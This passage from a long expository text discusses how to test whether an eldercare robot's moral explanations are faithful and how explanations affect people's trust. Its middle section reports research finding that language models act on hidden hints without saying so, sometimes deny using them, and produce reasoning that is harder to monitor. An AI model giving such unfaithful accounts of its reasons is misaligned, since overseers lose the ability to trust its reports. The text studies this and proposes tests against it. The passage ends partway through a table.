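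The guarantees in the table hold only if the engineers have implemented the method correctly, and none of them ensures that the values are right.

| Method | Question answered | Knowledge needed | Guarantee | Cost | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BDI goal tree | What was the robot trying to do, and why in this way? | Goals, plans, conditions and preferences | The answer matches the tree and the recorded steps | People have to write the tree; explaining is fast | Presents a step that enabled another as if that were its purpose |
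| Causal model (HERA) | Why does this principle permit or forbid the action? | Causes, intentions and the value of each consequence | The verdict follows from the model and the principle | Models built by hand; minutes of computing for some principles | A small change in the model reverses the verdict |
| Logic program or deontic logic | Which rules and facts led to the conclusion? | Rules, exceptions and facts | The conclusion follows from the rules | Expert work on the rules; long proofs | People cannot follow the proof, or missing information counts as false |
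| Governor with model checking | Why did the system not do this, and could it ever do that? | Prohibitions, a formal model and properties to check | The property holds in every situation in the model | The number of situations grows quickly | The model omits something, or nobody checks the property that matters |
| Feature attribution | Which inputs influenced the output most? | Access to the system and a baseline for comparison | The scores follow the method's definition, sometimes only approximately | Many runs of the system | People mistake an influence for a reason |
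| Generic counterfactual | What small change would have altered the result? | Access to the system and a measure of similarity | The changed input does give a different output | A new search for each decision | The smallest change is morally irrelevant |
| Argumentation | What defeated the case for each alternative? | Duties, scores and a learned principle | No accepted argument attacks another | Many judgements from ethicists | Says nothing about options that never had an argument |
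| Weighing | How much did each reason count, given what was uncertain? | Probabilities, relevances and utilities | The choice has the highest total | The number of possible states grows quickly | The result depends on arbitrary scales |
| Ranked defaults | Which reason took priority? | Rules, priorities and an adviser's corrections | The action fits a consistent set of binding rules | Continuing work for the adviser | Ignores differences of degree and leaves unranked conflicts unexplained |

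## Checking that the stated reasons are the ones that decided

A robot with a good method for producing explanations can still give a false one, and the false explanation may sound just like a true one. Someone therefore has to check the explanation against how the robot made the decision. The difficulty of this check depends mostly on whether the decision came from explicit rules or from a neural network.

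### Faithful, plausible and accurate explanations

An explanation can be plausible, meaning that it convinces the person who hears it, without being faithful to what produced the decision. If a robot warns about a missed dose and cites the danger of missing it, that reason is plausible whether or not the robot's program used it to decide. A faithful explanation can also fail to reassure people, for example if the robot says it gave the warning because of a note in its maintenance log.

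*RFEval* (2026), a benchmark for language models that write out their reasoning, divides faithfulness into two conditions. *Stance consistency* requires the reasoning, explanation and answer to support the same conclusion, with no unexplained jump between them. A robot that lists reasons for leaving the patient alone and then calls the nurse without explanation fails this condition. *Causal influence* requires the reasoning to affect what follows. If the robot would have called the nurse regardless of the reasoning it wrote, it fails this condition even if that reasoning is flawless.

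Neither condition requires the considerations to be accurate. A robot can faithfully report that it acted on a fact that is not a fact.

### Where a symbolic robot's faithfulness begins

The Andersons' robot ranks its actions by duty scores, so an explanation taken directly from the ranking accurately shows how the robot's perceptions and scores led to its choice. Any earlier error carries over into the explanation undetected. If the camera registers a swallowed pill as a refusal, the patient can at least correct the robot when it mentions the refusal.

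A wrong duty score is harder to catch. Suppose the refused pill is a vitamin tablet that is harmless to miss, so that the correct score for preventing harm is 0 for all six actions. Keep the other published scores and the ten clauses as they are. Subtracting the scores for warning from those for looking for a task then gives:

(0, -1, 0, 2, 0, 1, 0)

This meets clauses u3, u4 and u5, and looking for a task also ranks above the other four actions. The robot should therefore leave her alone, but it can't tell a vitamin tablet from a heart drug, so it uses the usual scores, warns her, and explains that missing the dose could harm her. Each step follows from the principle, and the robot's explanation includes the duty that decided its action, yet the patient now wrongly believes that missing her tablet could harm her.

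Other symbolic designs have the same limit. Baum and colleagues assume that their hospital robot has appropriate and justified probabilities for the tasks behind each request, and the moral module in GRACE reasons from partial observations. A manufacturer therefore has to check the inputs separately, for instance by counting how many registered refusals were real and asking a pharmacist to review the harm scores.

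### Explanations written by a language model

Suppose the manufacturer replaces the principle with a language model, a neural network that has learned to continue text. Given a description of the room, the model selects one of the six actions and generates an explanation for the patient. A *reasoning model* first generates written working, which researchers call a chain of thought.

A language model generates both its choice and its explanation as text, one piece at a time. If it names the action first, the explanation cannot have caused the choice. Reasoning written before the action can influence it, because the earlier text becomes part of the model's input, but nothing guarantees that it does. Training usually rewards answers that people approve of or that a program can check, and a well-written justification can earn approval without matching the computation that produced the choice.

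Such a model could defend almost anything the robot did. It could justify a warning by the danger to the patient, silence by her right to refuse, and a call to the nurse by the need for human judgement. *MoReBench* (2025), a benchmark of moral reasoning, shows that the quality of a justification reveals little about its role in the decision. It contains 1,000 moral dilemmas. For each one, specialists in moral philosophy wrote at least 20 criteria for good reasoning and weighted them from -3 to 3. A language model judges which criteria a piece of reasoning meets.

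The 14 models it tested, all from 2025 or earlier, did well at avoiding harmful advice and less well at weighing one consideration against another. Averaged over the models, their written working satisfied 81% of the criteria for the former and 48% for the latter. (For closed models such as GPT-5, the benchmark mostly had to grade a generated summary of the working.)

To check that the criteria did not favour one side, the researchers took 30 of the dilemmas, each with two possible actions, and had experts write good reasoning for both. The two sets of reasoning scored 0.53 and 0.55 on average, with no significant difference. This is sensible for a benchmark, but it also means that good reasoning was available for either action, so a high score cannot show that a model chose its action because of the reasoning it gave.

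### Changing one fact at a time

The basic test of faithfulness is to change one fact in the situation and check whether the decision and the stated reason change together. A tester can do this without access to the model's internals. Changing a morally relevant fact that was cited as decisive should affect the decision. Morally irrelevant cues should not affect it, but if one does, the explanation should mention it.

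The explanation itself can suggest what to change. *Position* (2026), a paper that argues for training language models to be self-consistent, builds each new version of a question from the factors that the model's reasoning called decisive. For the refused dose, the whole procedure could look like this:

1. *Fix a base case.* The patient has refused a heart drug that is dangerous to miss, and nobody has warned her yet. Run the robot on this case 50 times, and record each action and the reason it gives.
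2. *Derive a prediction from the reason.* If the robot says it warned her because missing the drug is dangerous, it should act differently when missing the drug is harmless.
3. *Change only that fact.* Replace the heart drug with a vitamin tablet and run the case another 50 times.
4. *Restore the heart drug and add an irrelevant cue.* This could be a line in the maintenance notes saying that "notify" is the expected answer. Also run the case with a neutral line of the same length, in case any extra text changes the result.
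5. *Replace the reasoning.* Following the idea in *RFEval*, insert working that argues for leaving her alone. If neither the later reasoning nor the action ever changes, the written working probably has little influence.
6. *Compare every change with the variation in the base case.*

The last step matters because language models sometimes answer the same question differently. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026), in *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, put everyday dilemmas to four models three times each, and the models' verdicts varied in about 4% to 13% of cases. Without that baseline, a tester would mistake some of this variation for an effect of the cue.

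| Change | Action | Stated reason | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vitamin tablet | Leaves her alone | Missing the tablet does no harm | Pass |
| Vitamin tablet | Warns her | Missing the dose is dangerous | Fail: the danger did not decide, or the robot ignored the change |
| Vitamin tablet | Warns her | The care plan asks for a warning after any refusal | Fail: if this was enough for a warning, the base case should have mentioned it |
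| Maintenance note | Warns her | Missing the drug is dangerous | Pass |
| Maintenance note | Calls the nurse | The note says to notify | Faithful explanation of a bad decision |
| Maintenance note | Calls the nurse | Missing the drug is dangerous | Fail: the explanation hides the cue |

Suppose the robot calls the nurse in 2 of 50 runs of the base case and in 30 of 50 when the note is added, while adding the neutral line makes no difference. The note then accounts for about 28 of the calls. If only 6 explanations mention it, the robot discloses the note's influence about a fifth of the time, and a nurse who reads the other explanations would think the robot called because of the patient's health.

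A pass is weaker evidence than a failure. If a tester finds no hidden influence in 100 runs with a certain cue, the true rate could still be about 3%, and the result doesn't cover cues that nobody tried. The test can also fail an honest robot if the patient has refused two dangerous drugs, since replacing one of them doesn't change the robot's action. A tester should therefore start with cases that contain only one strong reason for the action.

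### Cues that models use without mentioning them

Researchers have mostly run this test on exam questions, where nobody disputes that a hint in the margin is irrelevant. In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Turpin and colleagues (2023) gave GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 prompts that cued a particular answer. They either reordered the answer options in the worked examples so that the right answer was always "A", or had the user suggest an answer. On 13 tasks, these cues lowered accuracy by as much as 36 percentage points. Of the 426 explanations they reviewed that supported the cued answer, only one mentioned the cue.

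Another of their experiments comes closer to a moral judgement. The models read about two people and had to say which had done something, often discreditable, with only weak evidence against one of them. The researchers then swapped the evidence so that it pointed to the other person. A model that relied on the evidence would have changed its answer, but the models often chose the person who fitted a stereotype both times. They cited the evidence when it supported that choice and discounted it when it did not, so either explanation would have looked reasonable by itself.

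Those models did not write out their reasoning at length, as later reasoning models do. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Yanda Chen and colleagues (2025) tested two that did, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek R1. They asked each question with and without a hint and examined the cases where the model switched to the hinted answer. There were six kinds of hint, such as a user's suggestion or an answer hidden in the question's metadata. Claude mentioned the hint in 25% of these cases and R1 in 39%. When the hint was worded as information from unauthorized access to a system, Claude mentioned it in 41% of cases and R1 in 19%. Training with rewards for correct answers at first made Claude mention the hints more often, but the rate levelled off at 28% on one set of questions and 20% on another.

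A model can use hints like these without writing anything down, so the results may apply less to tasks that require long calculations. Unfortunately, choosing one of six actions for an eldercare robot is more like using a hint than doing a long calculation.

*Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) compares the working with the visible answer in 12 open-weight reasoning models, whose parameters anyone can download. In 10,506 cases where a misleading hint had influenced the model, the model acknowledged the hint only in the working 55.4% of the time, only in the answer 0.5%, in both about 32%, and in neither 11.8%. A patient who hears only the final answer would therefore miss the influence in about two cases out of three, while an investigator with the working would miss it in about one in eight. These figures look much better than those for Claude and R1, but they are poor evidence that reasoning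 models have become more faithful, because the models and hints differ. The gap between working and answer was widest for hints about consistency and for unethical hints, which is a concern for moral decisions.

*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that written reasoning can be faithful without mentioning the hint. This view has some merit, since every explanation leaves out most causes. A hint might prompt a model to re-examine its answer and find a good argument, which it then reports accurately. But an omission matters when knowing the missing cause would change what the listener does. A nurse would treat an alert differently if she knew about the maintenance note. *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026) also describes earlier findings that go beyond omission, in which models explicitly denied seeing any hint while using it.

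Newer models don't necessarily make the problem easier. In September 2026, OpenAI reported in *Safety overview: GPT-6 Astra* that the model's written reasoning had become harder to monitor.

### Moral verdicts and the reasons given for them

Moral questions usually have no agreed correct answer, so a tester can't detect a cue's influence from a drop in accuracy. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva took 2,939 dilemmas from a web forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. They edited the dilemmas and counted how often the verdicts of GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek V3 and Qwen2.5-72B changed. Trivial edits, such as changing the weather, flipped 7.5% of verdicts, which is within the noise. Retelling the same conflict from another point of view flipped 24.3%.

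In one dilemma, a man questioned his anxious girlfriend's decision to drink caffeinated tea, and three of the four models said that nobody was at fault. The researchers then replaced his closing question about whether he had been wrong with "I don't think I did anything wrong here." Three of the four now blamed him. Claude called him paternalistic, and DeepSeek said he should have respected her autonomy. But he had been just as paternalistic in the original version. His new confidence is arguably morally relevant, since it suggests that he would do it again. In that case the models should have mentioned it in their reasons, but the reasons the researchers quote are all about what he did to her.

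Asking for the explanation before the verdict also changed 22.8% of the verdicts on 100 unedited dilemmas, well above the noise. This suggests that written reasons can affect a moral verdict, although the content of the reasons may matter less than the change of format. Four reasoning models, which deliberate longer, still changed 19.4% of their verdicts across different ways of asking. Their verdicts were least stable on the dilemmas where they visibly checked their own conclusions, probably because those dilemmas were hard.

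*Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?* (Shaw, Hahn and colleagues, 2026) offers 60 short texts and pictures that could be added to the robot test as cues, such as an account of a foul smell or a pleasant picnic. The idea comes from psychology experiments in which smells and noise seemed to affect how people behave. When an unpleasant text came before a clear-cut scenario, Llama-3.2-3B became over 30% less likely, on average, to choose the action that follows a moral rule. Pleasant and neutral texts also lowered that model's score, so some of the effect came from adding any text at all. GPT-4.1 showed no significant shift when it judged other people's conduct. As a further control, *Incoherent by Design?* (2026) proposes assigning the model one ethical stance and varying the scenario only slightly, so that a change of moral theory cannot explain a change of verdict.

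*Reasoning or Rhetoric?* (Kasat, Singh and colleagues, 2026) compares verdicts with the reasons given for them in more than 600 answers by 13 models to six classic dilemmas. The reasons were classified by Lawrence Kohlberg's six stages of moral development, which run from fear of punishment to universal principles. The top two stages accounted for 86% of the models' answers, against roughly 20% for people. In most models, the choice of action corresponded to the stage of the reasons. A few, including GPT-OSS-120B and Llama 4 Scout, gave high-stage reasons but chose actions that Kasat and colleagues associate with lower stages, a mismatch they call moral decoupling.

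The mismatch is hard to interpret because Kohlberg classified people's reasons, not their choices. In his best-known dilemma, a man can steal a drug to save his wife, and someone may argue from universal principles for or against the theft, so neither action has an obvious stage. Kasat and colleagues also concede that behaviour alone cannot prove that the models learned moral language separately from moral decision-making. Changing a fact that the model called decisive, as in the robot procedure, would test whether its stated reasons decided its choice more directly than grading how advanced those reasons sound.

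### Evidence from inside the model

If the text cannot show which reasons decided the answer, a researcher can examine the numbers the network computes to produce it. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew, Lindsey and colleagues, 2026) introduced a tool for this called the Jacobian lens. According to *Do Language Models Have a Global Workspace?* (Bownds, 2026), the lens identifies the concepts that a model is ready to put into words, by measuring how each internal activation affects later output on average over many contexts. *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (Dehaene and Naccache, 2026) locates the representations of these concepts in a band of the network's intermediate layers.

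The lens might show that the maintenance note was active inside the robot's model while it wrote about the patient's heart. That would be useful evidence of a consideration missing from the written explanation. It would not show that the note determined the choice, since a model can be ready to mention something that had no effect on the choice. Even if the lens showed no unstated consideration, there could still be a hidden cause, because on Bownds's account most of the processing happens outside the representations available for report.

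In *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models*, Liga, Yu and Magnini (2026) looked for components specific to moral judgement in 14 open-weight models, all much smaller than the leading ones. They located attention heads (components that carry information from earlier words to later ones) whose output changes the answer to a moral prompt. Then they compared pairs of phrases that differed in a moral standard with pairs that differed in prudence, manners, taste or evidence. When the prompt contained the word "morally", the heads carried the same share of the effect in both groups, with a ratio of 1.00 (97.5% confidence interval 0.92 to 1.07). So a head that matters for a moral verdict may matter equally for a non-moral one, such as whether a mural is ugly.

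Other internal features that seemed moral mostly responded to the word "morally" in the prompt. An engineer who saw one of them activate in the robot might wrongly conclude that the robot was weighing a moral reason.

The models did represent which standard was at stake. When asked what kind of matter a phrase concerned, they favoured the human annotators' choice of standard 81% to 92% of the time. In eight of the models, Liga and colleagues used a Jacobian lens to find the internal direction associated with moral words. Removing this direction, or replacing it with the direction for another standard, weakened the preference for the morally better phrase by 2% to 11% in seven of the eight. Information about morality therefore has a small causal effect on these verdicts. The models only completed phrases and never had to justify a verdict, so the experiment does not make the comparison a care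 robot needs, between an internal reason and a stated one.

### Justifications composed afterwards

Perhaps the stated reasons need not be the ones that decided, as long as they justify the action. The psychologist Jonathan Haidt argued in 2001 that people mostly reach moral judgements by intuition and construct their reasons afterwards, and we routinely accept such reasons from nurses. An appeal court generally asks whether a judge's written reasons support the ruling, not what the judge was thinking. Benzmüller and Lomfeld would apply a similar standard to machines, and their governor looks for reasons after an opaque system has proposed an action.

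An act can be permissible even if the reason that led to it was a poor one. If the patient refused a drug that is dangerous to miss, the danger can justify the warning even if the robot gave it because of a maintenance note. The silly cause doesn't give her an extra complaint about the warning itself.

But trust concerns the next decision, and a reason that didn't influence this decision is a poor guide to the next. A nurse who believes that the robot responds to danger will expect a prompt call about a heart drug and no call about a vitamin tablet. If the robot follows notes instead, she will be wrong whenever the notes don't match the danger. The problem is worse in hard cases, where a capable model can nearly always find a respectable justification for whatever it did, just as the experts wrote equally good reasoning for opposite actions.

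For responsibility, a composed justification can be worse than none. Herbert, the manager in the hiring example, might have become suspicious if the program had listed April's college among its grounds. If it had instead cited her limited experience, that could have been true and even a legitimate ground for rejecting her, but Herbert would have lost the one clue from which he could have learned what he was taking part in.

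The objection is to reasons that don't affect decisions, and when someone composes them is only a rough sign of whether they do. A driver who swerves and works out a second later that she had seen a child may be giving the real reason. A judge's published reasons also affect later rulings, because lawyers cite them and a judge who ignores them can expect an appeal. Engineers could give a robot's justifications a similar role by storing each one as a commitment and flagging later decisions that conflict with it. The justification would still not reveal what caused the original warning, but it would become a better guide to the robot's later warnings.

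Until a robot passes the tests, the manufacturer can at least choose honest wording. The robot can say "A warning is appropriate because this drug is dangerous to miss," which asserts only that the warning was right. If it instead says "I warned you because this drug is dangerous to miss," it also asserts that the danger is why it gave the warning, and the manufacturer should have evidence of that before allowing this wording.

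## Testing explanations on the people who receive them

A robot's explanations can pass every test of faithfulness and still leave people worse off. For example, a true explanation may lead a nurse to accept alerts she would otherwise have checked. Detecting such effects requires giving people the explanations and observing what they do. Most experiments have instead measured how people feel about a system after receiving its explanation, which is easier.

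### Auditors and an expert system

Liao and colleagues chose to work on justification partly because of a result in Ye and Johnson's *The Impact of Explanation Facilities on User Acceptance of Expert Systems Advice* (1995). An expert system is a program that applies knowledge collected from specialists. Ye and Johnson simulated one for auditing and gave it three types of explanation: trace, justification and strategy. Suppose the system concludes that a company has overstated what its customers owe. A trace would list the rules it applied, a justification might be that customers rarely pay debts this old, and the strategy might be to check the largest accounts first.

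Twenty practising auditors evaluated the system's output in a laboratory. Explanations made its advice more acceptable to them, and justification changed their attitudes most. The sample was small, and auditors can assess an argument about accounts better than most patients can assess one about their medicine.

Ye and Johnson expected the findings to hold in other fields where decisions depend on judgement, have serious consequences and are hard to verify. A robot's decision to call a nurse is one such decision. But these are also the fields where a change of attitude is hardest to evaluate. If an auditor becomes more confident in a conclusion that nobody can check, he may be better informed or merely persuaded.

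### Justifying a decision that people reject

Moral decisions add another difficulty, because some people will think the robot was wrong even when it worked as intended. In *The Power of Justifications to Repair Human-Robot Trust, Even Under Moral Disagreement*, Malle and Phillips consider conflicts between norms, in which a robot can follow one norm only by violating another, so at least some people disapprove. For them, a justification goes beyond an explanation by also giving the norms and values that the action upheld.

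After the eldercare robot calls the nurse, it could give the patient either a mere explanation or a justification. "I called her because you refused your pill and my warning didn't work" is a mere explanation. It becomes a justification if the robot adds, "I am meant to protect you from harm, and I put that above leaving you undisturbed."

In three experiments with 3,596 participants in total, justifications reduced moral disapproval and restored the robot's perceived trustworthiness more than explanations alone did, even when participants disagreed with what the robot had done. Malle and Phillips conclude that people blame the robot for the particular action while still crediting it with a general competence to make trustworthy decisions. The direction of the effect seems well supported, since they replicated it. But a sample this large can detect very small effects, so statistical significance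 alone would not show that a justification matters much at a bedside.

A daughter may think the robot should have respected her mother's refusal, and still learn from the justification that it took the refusal into account and will probably do so again. That is a good reason for her trust to recover. But a robot that made up its justification could use the same words, and so could one that had mistaken a swallowed pill for a refusal. If her trust recovers equally in all three cases, she is responding to the wording and has learned nothing about the robot. A justification that restores trust despite moral disagreement is at least as useful to a dishonest manufacturer as to an honest one.

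The trust people lose in a robot depends on how it failed. In *Would You Trust Me Now?*, Mélot-Chesnel and De Graaf compared apology, denial and compensation in a laboratory study. People lost more moral trust when the robot's failure concerned its integrity, and lost trust in its performance when the failure concerned its competence. Denial caused more discomfort than apology or compensation after either kind of failure. Misreading a refusal is a failure of competence, so a robot should answer a complaint about it by admitting the mistake. Citing its duty to prevent harm would address moral trust rather than trust in its performance.

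People may also judge a robot by different standards from a nurse. *Sacrifice One For the Good of Many?* (Malle, Scheutz and colleagues, 2015) reports two online experiments with 316 participants. Participants expected robots more strongly than humans to sacrifice one person to save several, and blamed robots more for failing to do so. People might therefore blame a robot more than a nurse for leaving a patient alone, and an experiment that tests only justifications for intervening would miss this.

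An explanation that leaves out the norm can also mislead. In *Stealing Is Wrong... and Too Hard to Pull Off Successfully*, Hanson, Briggs and colleagues consider robots that receive a command which breaks a norm and which they also could not carry out. A robot that mentions only its incapacity may give the impression that it would otherwise have obeyed. If a relative tells the eldercare robot to hide a pill in the patient's food, "I can't reach the food" is true but a bad answer, because it may suggest that the robot is willing to hide the pill.

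### When people find the reason hard to believe

A justification can also reduce trust. Lebrun, Bartneck and Vonasch (2026), in *Plausible Explanations Reduce Phantom Cost Perception in HRI*, asked people to imagine that a stranger approaches them on a walk, explains that he has cookies left over from a meal with friends, and offers them one. In some versions the stranger also offers them $2 to eat it. In others, a small humanoid robot makes the same speech. Earlier studies had found that overly generous offers make people imagine hidden risks and bad intentions, known as "phantom costs".

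The 292 American participants each read one of the four versions. On a plausibility scale from 1 to 7, they gave an average of 5.45 to the claim that a person had just eaten cookies with friends, and 2.75 to the claim that a robot had. Participants who found the claim more plausible suspected fewer bad intentions, trusted the speaker more and were more willing to eat the cookie. In the statistical model, each extra point of plausibility was associated with about half a point more trust. Lebrun and colleagues had expected implausibility to reduce trust in the speaker's goodwill more than trust in its competence, but they found no difference.

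These are correlations, because Lebrun and colleagues measured plausibility instead of varying it. Someone who already trusts robots may be more willing to believe what one says, and the researchers did not ask about trust beforehand. The practical advice is still sensible, and a care robot should not say that it lay awake worrying about the patient.

However, people can't reliably spot a false explanation by judging its plausibility. Participants would probably have believed the robot more readily if it had said the cookies came from a baking demonstration, but that could have been just as untrue. People can reject a reason that conflicts with what they know about robots, but a false reason about a missed dose wouldn't conflict with that knowledge.

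### A weak average and many exceptions

Many papers on explainable AI assume that explanations increase trust. Kästner, Langer and colleagues (2021), in *On the Relation of Trust and Explainability*, call this the explainability-trust hypothesis and collect evidence against it. In one study, healthcare workers considered an automated scheduling decision equally fair with or without an explanation. Another found that too much information eroded trust, and in a third, explanations either had no effect on trust or reduced it. Other studies found that explanations increased trust.

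Kästner and colleagues offer three reasons why an explanation might not raise trust. The person may already trust the system as much as possible, the explanation may reveal a fault, or the person may be unable to understand it or use it to evaluate the system. The right response depends on the reason. An explanation has worked if a nurse trusts the robot less after reading that it treats a vitamin tablet as a vital drug. But if her trust doesn't rise because she couldn't follow the argument graph, the engineers need to rewrite the explanation.

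Kästner and colleagues suggested a meta-analysis, a study that combines the results of earlier ones, as a starting point for resolving this. Atf and Lewis later carried one out in *Is Trust Correlated with Explainability In AI?* (2025), although they did not test the three reasons. They found 1,305 papers from 2017 to 2024 and kept 90. The average correlation between explainability and trust was 0.196, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.174 to 0.218. A correlation of that size accounts for about 4% of the variation in trust. Atf and Lewis call it moderate in some places, but it is weak on the scale they use.

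The studies' results also varied widely around the average, and about 78% of that variation was more than chance would produce. A rough estimate from the spread that Atf and Lewis report puts the true correlation between 0.01 and 0.38 in most settings, so a manufacturer can't tell from the average what its own explanations will do. Atf and Lewis also say that 30 of the 90 studies measured trust with methods such as interviews and observation, and it is hard to see how all of those yielded a correlation.

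People sometimes trust a system for reasons that have little to do with explanations. Atf and Lewis describe a project in Vienna where residents used a tool that showed their carbon footprints. They appreciated the details of how it calculated the figures, but trusted it mainly because researchers had made it rather than a company. A patient might likewise trust her robot because the hospital recommended it.

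More importantly, even a perfect correlation with trust would not show that explanations are good for people. Trust should rise when the system is right and fall when it is wrong, so researchers who pool the two cases can't tell whether explanations help or harm. *Who to Trust, How and Why* (2023), a review of papers on AI ethics, found that many of them assumed that explanations would build trust and few discussed whether the explanations were accurate.

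### Following advice that is wrong

Over-reliance means following a system when it is wrong, so researchers who study it separate those cases from the ones where the system is right. Bansal and colleagues (2021), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, gave people an AI adviser about as accurate as they were. People and adviser together did better than either alone, but explanations did not add to the improvement. Explanations made people more likely to accept the adviser's recommendations, whether or not these were correct.

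An invented example shows how such an effect can look like success. A care robot makes 100 recommendations to nurses, and 80 are right. Each case has one good option and one bad one, so a nurse who rejects a wrong recommendation gets a good outcome.

| | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Right recommendations followed, out of 80 | 70 | 76 |
| Wrong recommendations followed, out of 20 | 12 | 18 |
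| All recommendations followed | 82 | 94 |
| Good outcomes | 70 + 8 = 78 | 76 + 2 = 78 |

With explanations, compliance rises from 82 to 94, and a survey would probably find that the nurses trust the robot more, but patients are no better off. The nurses have also nearly stopped telling right recommendations from wrong ones. Without explanations, they followed 87.5% of the right ones and 60% of the wrong ones, a difference of 27.5 percentage points. With explanations, the difference is 5 points.

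That loss becomes visible when the robot's accuracy changes. If *p* is the share of recommendations that are right and the nurses keep following right and wrong ones at the same rates, the share of good outcomes is:

Without explanations: 0.875*p* + 0.4(1 - *p*) = 0.4 + 0.475*p*

With explanations: 0.95*p* + 0.1(1 - *p*) = 0.1 + 0.85*p*

Nurses do equally well with or without explanations when *p* is 0.8. If the robot moves to a ward where it is right only 60% of the time, nurses reach 68.5 good outcomes in 100 without explanations and 61 with them. If it is right 95% of the time, explanations raise good outcomes from 85 to about 91, but nurses would do better still by obeying every time. In effect, these explanations make people more obedient, which helps only if the robot is reliable enough.

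Counting outcomes also gives every mistake the same weight. If following a wrong recommendation does three times as much harm as ignoring a right one, the harm in the original example rises from 46 units (12 × 3 + 10) to 58 (18 × 3 + 4).

### Explanations that people can check

*Trust, distrust, and appropriate reliance in (X)AI* (2023), a survey of experiments on user trust, notes that an explanation can help someone decide when to trust a prediction and when not to. The second use goes back to 2016, when Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a program to tell wolves from huskies on photographs in which the wolves had snow behind them, so that it learned to look for snow. Of 27 graduate students who saw its predictions, 10 trusted it. After they saw which parts of the pictures it had used, only 3 did.

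The explanation may have worked because the students could see the fault at a glance. This is consistent with five experiments with 731 participants, reported in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2023), in which people solved mazes with help from a simulated AI. Explanations reduced over-reliance when they made checking the AI's answer easy compared with solving the maze alone. Vasconcelos and colleagues argue that people weigh the effort of checking an answer against the benefit.

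This suggests that the parts of the robot's alert will affect the nurse differently. "I registered a refusal at 9:05, and this is a heart drug" contains two claims that she can check by telephoning the patient and looking at the chart. "I put preventing harm above leaving her undisturbed" states a priority, which the nurse can only agree or disagree with. Stating this duty lets her dispute the robot's values, as Vredenburgh's argument for a right to explanation requires, but it won't help her discover that the pill is a vitamin tablet. Based on the evidence from Malle and Phillips, it is also the part of the alert most likely to win her over.

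Advice from language models raises the same concern. Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl found in 2023 that an early version of ChatGPT gave inconsistent advice about whether to sacrifice one person to save five. The advice influenced people's judgements even when they knew a chatbot had written it, and they underestimated its influence. In a later paper, *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification* (2025), the researchers found that people followed advice no more readily when it came with reasons. The same was true when the researchers attributed the advice to a moral adviser instead of a chatbot. They suspect that any advice offers an easy way out of a dilemma.

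That result seems to conflict with the others, in which justification made the auditors more favourable and restored trust in robots, but the studies measured different things. Ye and Johnson, and Malle and Phillips, asked what people thought of a system or its conclusions, while Krügel and colleagues measured whether people adopted the recommended judgement. A nurse may think better of a robot that gives reasons without being more likely to obey it. A test therefore needs to measure both attitude and behaviour, and to include a group that sees the robot's decision with no reasons.

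### Trustworthiness before trust

Kästner and colleagues conclude that engineers should aim primarily for trustworthiness. They define a system as trustworthy to a person in a context if it meets two conditions:

- The system works properly in that context.
- The person would be justified in believing this, if she came to believe it.

"Works properly" can include more than meeting the written requirements. A hiring program, for instance, has to be fair even if nobody listed fairness as a requirement. The justification condition makes trustworthiness relative to a person. A new program for detecting cancer may be trustworthy to the engineer who understands it but not to an oncologist who doesn't know how it works. An explanation can give the oncologist the grounds she lacks for trusting it, even if her attitude doesn't change.

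They defend this priority with practical and moral arguments. Designers control how a system works far better than they control what people think of it, which also depends on advertising, past experience and friends. People either stop trusting an untrustworthy system in the long run or keep trusting it by mistake, which can be disastrous. Trust also lasts longer when people can adjust it to what the system can do, because the system is then less likely to disappoint them.

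The practical argument is now somewhat weaker. If a sentence about values can restore a robot's perceived trustworthiness among people who reject its decision, designers have more control over trust than Kästner and colleagues supposed. But this strengthens the moral argument, because designers can more easily win trust that a robot doesn't deserve.

A trustworthy robot does no good if people ignore it. In the invented example, nurses without explanations ignored 10 sound recommendations, any of which could have concerned a heart drug. Kästner and colleagues accept that trust matters too and say that ideally one wants both trust and trustworthiness. Raising trust is a reasonable aim when people trust a reliable system too little, but it is a poor measure of success because we can't tell from a higher trust rating whether the robot deserved it.

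Kästner and colleagues clearly have accurate explanations in mind, but their definition of trustworthiness doesn't require them. It relies on an internalist notion of justification, on which a belief is justified by what the person holding it has access to. Suppose a robot works properly but gives the nurse a convincing false account of how it decides. Her belief that it works properly may be justified by what she can see, so the robot could count as trustworthy to her although it has deceived her. The faithfulness tests therefore have to come before any test on people.

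### Informing the patient or pressuring her

A robot's justification can affect whether a patient takes a pill as well as what she thinks of the robot. If she has refused a heart drug, "Missing it could harm you" is information she needs, but the same words about a vitamin tablet would pressure her without good reason. The warning would be manipulative if the robot's designers had chosen it because it gets patients to take their pills, whether or not missing them is harmful.

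Asking patients whether they approve would not settle this. *Robots that lie*, published by PsyPost, summarises a study in which people approved most of a robot that lied to a patient, because the lie spared her unnecessary pain. Participants could think of justifications for every deception in the study. Some suggested that a housecleaning robot might film for security reasons, though most thought its hidden filming could not be justified. People tended to blame unacceptable deceptions on the robot's developers or owners. Approval shows that people agree with the robot's aim, but they can agree with it even when the lie takes a choice away from the patient.

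A test of an explanation is more informative if it checks whether the patient's response depends on the facts. A true justification should persuade people more when the danger is real. If it persuades them to take a vitamin tablet as often as a heart drug, they are responding to the wording. Giving patients more say is an alternative to persuading them better. *Trustworthy Conflict Resolution in Human-Robot Interactions* (Welzel, Wohlrab and Obaid, 2025) recommends balancing automation with user involvement when handling conflicts, to foster trust.

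### A test plan for the eldercare robot

The manufacturer should run the plan below only on a version whose reasons have passed the faithfulness tests. The numbers in the plan are proposals, and the manufacturer should set the final numbers in writing before collecting any data.

*Nurses.* As in the requirement for the refused dose, each nurse accepts or disputes 40 simulated alerts, of which 10 are deliberately wrong:

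- In four, the patient has swallowed the pill and the robot registered a refusal.
- In three, the robot treats a harmless missed dose as dangerous.
- In three, the robot calls without having warned the patient first.

Every nurse also gets the patient's chart, a photograph of the pill cup and the robot's log of its actions, so she can find each error without an explanation. Four randomly assigned groups of nurses see the same decisions with different texts.

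| Group | Text in the alert | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Decision only | "Please respond to this patient." | Shows what nurses do without reasons |
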